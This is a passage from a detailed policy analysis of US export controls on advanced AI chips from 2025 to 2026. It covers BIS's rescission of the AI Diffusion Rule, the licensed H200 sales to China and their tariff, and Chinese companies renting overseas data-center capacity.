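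In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, that it had told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime, and that a replacement would come "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS cited the burden on industry, the harm to relations with the countries in the middle group and the effect on American innovation, according to Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary heading BIS, promised to share AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. That week President Trump was visiting Middle Eastern countries whose chip imports the rule would have capped.

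BIS published three guidance documents alongside the announcement. One warned that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked violating US controls. Another gave advice on spotting diversion, and the third covered cloud customers who train AI models.

Commerce made the announcement in a press release and did not change the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was legally a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then disapprove it by a special procedure. Commerce argued that it had only begun rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026), GAO agreed that the planned rescission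 was not yet a final decision. But the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was definitive and applied to everyone, so GAO concluded that the order was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress. BIS still did not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

When BIS extended the license requirement for powerful chips worldwide in January 2025, it also rewrote the 2023 provisions that this made redundant. The control on buyers with Chinese parent companies, in section 744.23, then covered only the weaker 3A090.b chips. BIS later stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement but left the rule's text in place, so a seller reading the regulations literally could conclude that an H100 for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed no license.

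BIS rejected that reading on May 31, 2026, when it issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied to such subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) said the guidance addressed industry confusion. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* blamed the non-enforcement announcement for the loophole and reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped through it. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they had already received.

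### The drafts that came to nothing

BIS took 18 months to publish a replacement. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), written by a lawyer, criticized BIS for withdrawing the old rule before it had a new one. This criticism is a little unfair because the 2023 controls still covered about 40 countries, but during those months BIS had no limit on the number of chips that buyers in other countries could accumulate.

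Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Commerce had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, out of concern that chips were reaching China through them. Commerce did not issue that rule, but it included both countries in its November 2026 license requirements.

Commerce got further with a second draft, which it sent in late February 2026 to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the office that coordinates the review of regulations within the government. The draft set stricter conditions for larger orders. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, citing Reuters, described fast approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which are much faster than the H100. Buyers of larger numbers would have needed Commerce's permission before applying for a license, and would have had to disclose their business activities and admit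 US inspectors. An organization that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would probably have needed its government to negotiate security assurances with Washington, and would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

Commerce had reportedly made a similar demand when it licensed sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, asking them to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure in their own countries. Extending that condition to other countries would have roughly doubled what buyers there had to spend. The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system on a Friday in March, without explanation. A US official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

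Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a middle-group country could get more chips by offering better security. The 2026 draft also included security requirements, but it added a payment of sorts for the largest buyers. That payment does nothing to stop chips from reaching China.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that this removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights and its foreign direct product rule, the exceptions for first-group countries and low-volume orders, and the approval program for data centers. BIS introduced a new license requirement for data centers that rent more than 12 million aggregate TPP to Chinese and other covered companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that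 the old low-volume exception allowed more than twice that amount. The two limits are not directly comparable, however, because the exception counted the chips a buyer received in a year and was never open to Chinese companies.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept two important parts of the rule. One is the license exception for Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, as long as the products are ultimately destined for customers outside those places. Companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot use it, and exporters must record how many controlled items enter and leave each facility. BIS had covered such work in 2023 with a temporary license that expired at the end of 2025. The exception became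 more useful in November 2026, when BIS began to require licenses for Malaysia and Thailand. BIS exempted chips destined for companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the supplier reports the shipments. But without the manufacturing exception, a Malaysian-owned server factory would need a license to receive chips for a Japanese customer's servers, for example.

The other part is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Before January 2025, BIS could use that rule to claim jurisdiction over a chip made in Taiwan only if it was going to certain countries or to a company with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A Taiwanese-made GPU shipped directly to a Brazilian company in São Paulo could have been outside US jurisdiction unless it contained enough American components. Since the AI Diffusion Rule, the foreign direct product rule has applied to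 advanced chips regardless of destination. BIS relies on this scope in its November 2026 rule, which requires licenses for Brazil and for data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies, even though most of the chips are made outside the United States.

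## Nvidia's H20 and H200: reopening sales to China

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to ship the H20 to China, Macau and the other D:5 countries. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS's published rules limited neither measure, so it used the letter to restrict the H20 without rewriting them. It told Nvidia that the license was needed because H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

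Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments because few customers elsewhere wanted a chip weakened for China. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308 and warned of charges of up to $800 million.

Three months later the government reversed itself, and Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured it of licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that it would be good to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. BIS began issuing licenses in August. President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips, and said he had first asked for 20 percent.

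The government never wrote this payment into a regulation, and it is hard to see how it could have, because ECRA forbids fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The legal question stayed mostly theoretical because China then discouraged the purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31 over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

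### The President's decision on the H200

On December 8, 2025, a few weeks after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. "$25% will be paid to the United States of America," he wrote, according to ArcaMax. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its TPP is therefore also 15,832, or 6.7 times that of the H20. The government allowed sales of the much stronger H200 eight months after it blocked the H20.

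Congress reacted before BIS had written a rule. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, much as it does for arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20. In January, Mast's committee advanced his chip bill 42 to 2, according to Roll Call (2026), although David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it.

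### The rule of January 15, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the President's decision with a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it put into effect on publication without asking for comments. The rule changed only how BIS reviews some license applications.

A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth", the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies. It performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

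BIS also limited the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia could not use it for a new chip designed to stay under the limits, as the H800 and H20 had been.

For qualifying chips, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. It kept the presumption of denial for chips sent directly to China from other countries and for chips sent to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. H200s shipped from the United States to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would therefore get case-by-case review if they went to Beijing, but would face a presumption of denial if they went to a ByteDance data center in Malaysia. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China.

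The exporter has to certify that the order will not delay deliveries of any of its advanced chips to American customers, and that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related production processes, so while Blackwell customers were waiting, Nvidia could hardly have made this promise, taken literally, except for H200s it already had in stock. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but it did not explain how it would determine what a foundry would otherwise have produced.

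The rule caps exports of a chip model to China and Macau at 50 percent of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. Volume is measured in chips in the rule's introduction and in aggregate TPP in the regulation, but for a single model with fixed specifications the two measures give the same limit. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s for use in the United States, it could export 500,000, with an aggregate TPP of 7.9 billion. US shipments are counted from the model's first US deliveries to the date of the application, so the cap grows with US sales. A chip sold only in China, as the H20 essentially was, would have a cap of zero.

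Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample it selects from each batch. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes a BIS press release that mentions verifying "performance and security", but the regulation requires testing only for performance. The test can therefore catch a chip that is faster than declared but cannot show where it will go.

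**Remote users.** The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, which matters because several of the likely buyers rent out computing power. The exporter must:

- confirm that no military, intelligence or weapons user, and no party on the Entity List, will get remote access;
- describe the buyer's screening procedures and the physical security of the site; and
- list intended cloud customers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

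If the buyer runs a cloud service, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not share the weights of models trained on the chips with users not listed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) called the remote-access conditions a significant departure from BIS's longstanding position that access to a cloud service is not in itself an export. BIS avoided that legal question by attaching the conditions to hardware sales.

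If an exporter neither provides these certificates nor commits to supplying them before shipping, BIS reviews its application under the earlier presumption of denial. BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 license applications a year.

### The 25 percent tariff

The rule contains no charge, although *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, lists the government's 25 percent share of revenue among its conditions. The government collected its share through a tariff instead. On January 14, the day before the rule took effect, the White House announced a 25 percent tariff on imports of a narrow group of chips at the level of the H200 and MI325X. It used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security.

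Morgan Lewis lists tariff exemptions for chips used in US data centers, research, startups, public agencies and most consumer and industrial products. The tariff therefore applies mainly to chips on their way to another country. An H200 that Nvidia imports for a data center in Texas incurs no tariff. If the same chip enters the US for testing and then goes to Tencent, the importer owes 25 percent of its value, or $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. An H200 for a customer in Brazil can ship directly from Taiwan without passing through US customs.

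The requirement to export from the United States thus brings the chips to an American laboratory and lets customs officers tax them as imports. A tariff on imports also avoids, at least in form, the constitutional ban on taxing exports, and it is not a license fee. A court might not accept a tariff that falls almost entirely on goods for export.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

For months the public did not know how BIS was handling the applications. ECRA entitles the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committees to the license files on request. The senior Democrats on two of those committees, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, demanded the files from BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler. Mast published the data on November 19, 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly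 Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

The documents cover 54 applications from December 2025 to May 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) that, by its count, BIS had approved 21, returned nine without a decision, denied one and was still reviewing 23. The nine returned applications included all five for Chinese companies' data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which together covered more than 1.1 million Nvidia chips. That is consistent with the presumption of denial that the January rule kept for such sites.

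The table lists the largest buyers named in press reports. It combines iXBT's totals with the split between suppliers from Mathur (2026), *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Supplier, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 75,000 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 75,000 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD |
| Didi | 99,780 | 24,780 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD |
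| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| Li Auto | 8,260 | |
| Great Wall Motor | 4,800 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

The figure of 75,000 recurs so often that BIS was probably applying it as a limit per supplier and customer, though the January rule contains no such limit. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

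The approved chips have an aggregate TPP of at least 13.9 billion, even counting the faster AMD chips as H200s. Within six months, BIS had approved more than 17 times Malaysia's three-year allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May 11, 2026. On July 14, Kessler told Mast's committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

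US review and licensing explain some of this delay. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions. After that, China's own limits mattered more. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running the models. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under import licenses that China granted case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

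About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, CNA). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China, but Hong Kong has its own customs border, so a chip there has already left American control and still needs Beijing's permission to reach a data center in Shanghai.

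Lack of demand cannot explain the stockpile of 600,000 H200s just across the border from mainland China. By the end of October a server with eight of the chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, around three times the price a year earlier. The price could not have stayed so high unless a barrier at the border was keeping the chips out.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, though. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25, and less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue, at most about $1 billion, for the quarter before. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy fewer than 120,000 H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) adds that the $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper generation, so the H200's share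 may be smaller. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or some had arrived by other routes, or the stockpile estimate is too high.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included no such sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. The halt was Nvidia's decision, and BIS left the case-by-case policy in place. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200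 Chips to China* (2026).

### Does selling help the United States?

Nvidia's results for the quarter to October 2026 weaken the industry's claim that sales in China pay for American research. According to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Licensed sales to China made up 2.2 percent of data-center revenue. For the next quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, assuming no data-center sales to China.

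China could have bought much more. At $30,000 each, the approved chips would have cost about $26 billion, and all the chips requested about $100 billion. But a company with more orders than it can fill gains little from additional customers, because a wafer used to make H200s for Tencent cannot also be used to make newer chips for an American buyer. The January rule's certificate on foundry capacity is based on this kind of scarcity. If demand elsewhere fell, Chinese orders would matter more to Nvidia. The government earned a modest $600 million, which is 25 percent of $2.4 billion.

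**Dependence on American technology.** Kessler defended the January rule by saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang had long argued that keeping American chips out of China would only help Chinese competitors. On this view, developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs with Nvidia's software, so every sale makes it harder for Huawei to win them over.

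Judging by the prices, Chinese companies wanted the chips, and CNA reported that the H200 was still ahead of the Chinese alternatives. But the argument leaves out the Chinese government, which wants to avoid dependence for the same reason Lutnick wanted to create it. If the July instructions were as reported, Beijing was letting in enough H200s to help with training, where its own chips are weaker, while reserving much of the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. That would be a poor result for an American policy meant to hold back those suppliers. The April 2025 letter probably made things worse, because Chinese buyers learned from it that Washington could cut off a chip already on the market.

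Mast argues that any advantage the chips give China will help its armed forces, and has pointed to AI's role on the battlefields in Iran, Russia and Ukraine. After he released the license data, critics focused on Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Together they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total approved. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

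The timing weakens the criticism somewhat, because only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the licenses. The Pentagon had added the other three in February but then withdrawn that version, and it listed them again in June. The list also does not by itself prohibit exports. The data record only permissions to buy, so they cannot show that a military unit used any of the chips.

Still, BIS's own earlier reasoning supports the critics. In 2023 BIS said that it could not rely on separating civilian from military buyers in China, but under the January rule it relies on a Chinese company's screening procedures and an American exporter's certificate to do that. The 50 percent cap does little to solve this problem, because a weapons laboratory might need only a few thousand chips, and a buyer with 75,000 could supply that much computing power without anyone outside the company noticing.

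At a House hearing in January 2026, Mast said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell freely there. According to Nextgov, the witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but they warned that better access to American chips would speed up its progress. In April, after a classified briefing, Mast and House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford said export controls had strengthened the American advantage. Both men favor tighter controls, and outsiders cannot check their claim because they published no figures.

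With 10,000 H200s, about what several Chinese companies are reported to have received, a developer would need 117 days at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. With the 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent, the same run would take about a week. Even 10,000 is almost five times the number of chips that DeepSeek used to train V3. The deliveries so far are therefore useful to Chinese developers, but full delivery would have helped them far more, and Beijing was the main reason it did not happen.

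The licensing figures also exclude Nvidia's sales of products that are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules, and these sales may be larger. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of one such product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. At list price the cards would cost more than $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter.

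## Renting chips abroad before November 2026

ByteDance could rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia, though it could not buy them. A company in Beijing can send code and training data over the internet to a data center abroad, train a model there for weeks or months, and download the model's weights. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about an hour and a half. The company can then run the model on whatever chips it has in China.

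Chinese AI companies usually lease this capacity from a non-Chinese operator that owns the chips. TechSpot quotes a data-center executive in Singapore who called the arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware while complying with the export rules.

### ByteDance and Aolani

The best-documented deal became public in March 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with Singapore-based Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips, or 72 in each rack-sized system. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $70,000 per chip including its share of the rack.

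Aivres builds Nvidia chips into servers. Aolani buys the servers, according to The Standard's *Chinas ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips WSJ reports*, and the Chinese company ByteDance uses them. ByteDance planned to use the chips for research outside China and for its customers around the world. Aivres is also Chinese-owned, since it is the American arm of the server maker Inspur, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

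At a TPP of about 36,000 per chip, the order comes to 1.3 billion TPP, as much as 82,000 H100s. That is more than the whole of Malaysia's three-year allocation for ordinary licenses under the AI Diffusion Rule. With that rule unenforced, Aivres could apparently fill the order without a license:

- Neither Malaysia nor Singapore was on BIS's 2023 list of countries that needed a license for advanced chips.
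- Aolani had no headquarters or parent company in China, so the 2023 test for Chinese buyers did not apply to it.
- When ByteDance logged in from elsewhere, nobody shipped anything.

Under BIS's reading of the rules, Aivres would have needed a license if ByteDance's own Malaysian subsidiary had ordered the racks. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted H200s for their own data centers in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications. ChinaTalk calculates that those chips would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies were renting from everyone else.

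It is unclear how much of the Aolani cluster ever ran. In March the company said it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware. A later Wall Street Journal article, carried by Mint, says the company had about $2.5 billion worth at the beginning of the year, a figure that may include equipment on order. The article also reports that Aolani pitched itself to investors in 2025 as a way to connect Chinese customers with advanced chips, though the company says it always meant to build a global customer base.

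Some other operators in the region wrote clauses into their contracts with Chinese customers that let them cut off service if US export controls changed.

Most of this business was in Johor. ChinaTalk found that three Johor sites had about 94 percent of the computing power at publicly tracked data centers outside China whose tenants are probably Chinese. The data-center company DayOne runs the two largest, and gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Most of the remaining capacity is at a site on the Indonesian island of Batam that belongs to Oracle, an American company. Oracle had also reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern.

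### Why the rules did not clearly apply

BIS had treated rented computing as a service since at least January 2009, when it issued an advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing. It reasoned that a provider of computing capacity sends the customer no goods, software or technology, so the service is not subject to the EAR. If a customer uploads a controlled file to a server abroad, the customer is the exporter. In 2011 BIS used the same reasoning to conclude that cloud companies needed no export license to employ foreign system administrators.

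The EAR treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But someone who runs a program on an H100 does not learn how to make the chip. This distinction made sense in 2009, when the main worry about computers was that an adversary would get the machine or the know-how, but an AI developer mostly wants the result of the calculation.

BIS's 2023 control on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent did not expressly include rented computing, as an article in the National Law Review points out, and companies continued to rent on the assumption that it was legal. The control could be read more broadly, since Aolani's racks were arguably "for" ByteDance. According to the same article, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China.

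The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, identifies a second gap, which is that Chinese companies could rent chips inside the United States. A server that stays in the country has not been exported, so export controls do not apply to it, regardless of who uses it.

BIS knew about the problem by October 2023, when it asked cloud companies to comment on whether they could comply with further regulation and how they would recognize a customer developing a large AI model. Recognizing one is hard because providers normally rent out machines without looking at what runs on them. Heavy use of thousands of connected chips for several weeks is a strong hint, but a provider that sees only the load cannot tell a language model from a weather simulation.

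Commerce tried a different approach in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. Each company would have had to:

- collect and verify a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and do the same for the people who ultimately owned the account;
- make sure that foreign resellers of its service did so too;
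- certify its procedures to Commerce every year; and
- report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

Commerce could also have ordered a company to restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries. The proposal relied on the President's emergency economic powers rather than export-control law. It also relied on two executive orders, one from January 2021 about hackers who rent American servers and one from October 2023 about AI.

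The proposal would have helped the government see who was renting from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, but would not by itself have stopped a Chinese company from renting. It also would not have applied to Aolani, a foreign company with its own chips, unless Aolani was reselling an American provider's service. Commerce had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back.

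The third attempt was the guidance on AI training that BIS published in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS warned that a seller might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud company that would train AI models for customers headquartered in China or another D:5 country. But this applied only if the seller knew that the cloud company would do so and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence user. American cloud companies faced a similar restriction on their own services. BIS already controlled all items for those uses, so the guidance mostly explained how existing prohibitions applied to a new business.

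A seller that believed ByteDance wanted to improve a chatbot therefore had no reason to think it needed a license. The guidance may even have reassured companies, since BIS warned only about weapons and spying and so seemed not to object to other uses.

BIS also advised sellers to check new customers more carefully if their data centers could supply more than 10 megawatts to advanced chips, enough for roughly 7,000 H100s. Aolani's 500 racks would draw around 60 megawatts. To follow this advice, Aivres would have had to look closely at the project. It would probably have found a commercial Chinese tenant, which the guidance did not prohibit.

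### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in April 2025 to give BIS explicit authority over rented chips. The House had passed a version in the previous Congress. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the bill's text and the floor debate.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction in another location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", although prosecutors would have to prove the same criminal intent as before.

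ECRA currently has the President control the movement of items (exports, reexports and in-country transfers) and certain activities of Americans, such as helping to build weapons. The bill adds remote access by foreign persons to these controls and inserts "remote access" into the sections on licensing, penalties and enforcement. Providing access without a required license would become a violation, as shipping a chip without one already is. This would cover chips in both Virginia and Johor, since both can be under US jurisdiction.

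BIS would have to write a regulation before the bill prohibited any rental. It would also have to tell one House committee and one Senate committee what risk it was addressing, how the regulation would address that risk and what the regulation might cost the economy. The committees could not block the regulation.

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan presented the bill as a matter of consistency, telling the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington, a cosponsor, said the definition covered access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text the House voted on covers any foreign person, with no list of countries, and lets Commerce decide whom to restrict. This gives BIS far more discretion than Baumgartner's description suggests. Representative Gabe Amo, the Democrat who managed the debate for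 his party, supported the bill but complained that President Trump had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

Nobody spoke against the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 51 to 0. On January 12, 2026, the House passed it 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record. The House used a procedure for uncontroversial bills that requires a two-thirds majority, which was 261 votes that day.

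Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (WTFVote, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate sent both bills to its Banking Committee. In early December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the act as pending legislation. By then BIS had issued its November rule without the act, and lawyers disagree over whether BIS had the authority.

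If the bill becomes law, the work of complying will fall mainly on cloud companies. The Carnegie Endowment expects that they would have to verify that their customers and the final users are either unrestricted or licensed. It also argues for covering American and foreign data centers together, because Chinese companies that lost access to one would turn to the other. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips, and concluded that the bill would require more checks on customers.

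### The guidance of May 31, 2026

While the bill was still before Congress, BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026, that the 2023 license requirement still applied to Chinese companies that take delivery of chips abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) adds that BIS pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, a hint that it might examine past sales.

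The permission to keep using chips already delivered covered only "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR, and it lasted "until further notice".

The guidance also left unclear whether the Aolani arrangement needed a license. In Greenberg Traurig's summary, the license requirement concerns companies that receive the chips, and ByteDance used Aolani's racks but never received them. The law firm advised sellers to check the headquarters and parent of the "end user", not just the immediate customer, and ByteDance could be considered the end user of the chips it rents. But the summary does not mention cloud tenants, and under BIS's older advice a tenant receives a service. A cautious seller might have applied for a license for the Aolani order in June 2026, while a less cautious one could have obtained legal advice that it didn't need one.

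The distinction gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips they would otherwise have bought. After May 2026, an H100 in a ByteDance subsidiary's data center in Johor clearly needed a license, but it might not have needed one if a Malaysian company next door owned it and rented it to ByteDance around the clock.

### Estimates of how much China rents

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24 percent of China's AI computing power by the end of the year and 31 percent by the end of 2027. Mint reported the institute's 2026 figure for smuggled chips as 22 percent, so by these estimates the legal and illegal routes supplied similar shares.

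ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article based on the South China Morning Post's coverage, gives the counts behind these percentages. The institute added up four sources of computing power, namely chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity on foreign cloud platforms. It converted them all into H100-equivalents, so that a B200, with about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, counts as 2.3 chips. It arrived at 1 million H100-equivalents of rented capacity out of 4.6 million in 2026, and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million at the end of 2027. (The rounded counts give 22 and 32 percent, close to the published shares.)

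On these figures, rentals would provide 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China was due to gain in 2027, more than the 24 percent alone would suggest, however it is read. The institute published the forecast before BIS issued the November rule, while urging the government to restrict rentals, so the 2027 figure is best read as an estimate of what would have happened without new restrictions.

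The estimate is uncertain. Rented chips never enter China, so they do not appear in its import statistics, and data-center companies rarely name their tenants. An analyst can estimate a building's size from its power supply, but has to infer who uses it from leases, leaks and financial reports. A Chinese customer can also rent through an intermediary in a third country.

The rented share also depends on the size of the other three categories. The research group Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but at the top of its range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled. If the Institute for Progress counted only half of the smuggled chips, the true total for 2026 would be about 5.6 million, and the rented share would fall from 24 to about 20 percent even though China rented the same amount.

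In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China's total compute was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It attributed more than a third of the total to remote access. In November, it used a new model and lowered that share to about a fifth.

| Estimate | Rented, H100-equivalents | China's total, H100-equivalents | Rented share |
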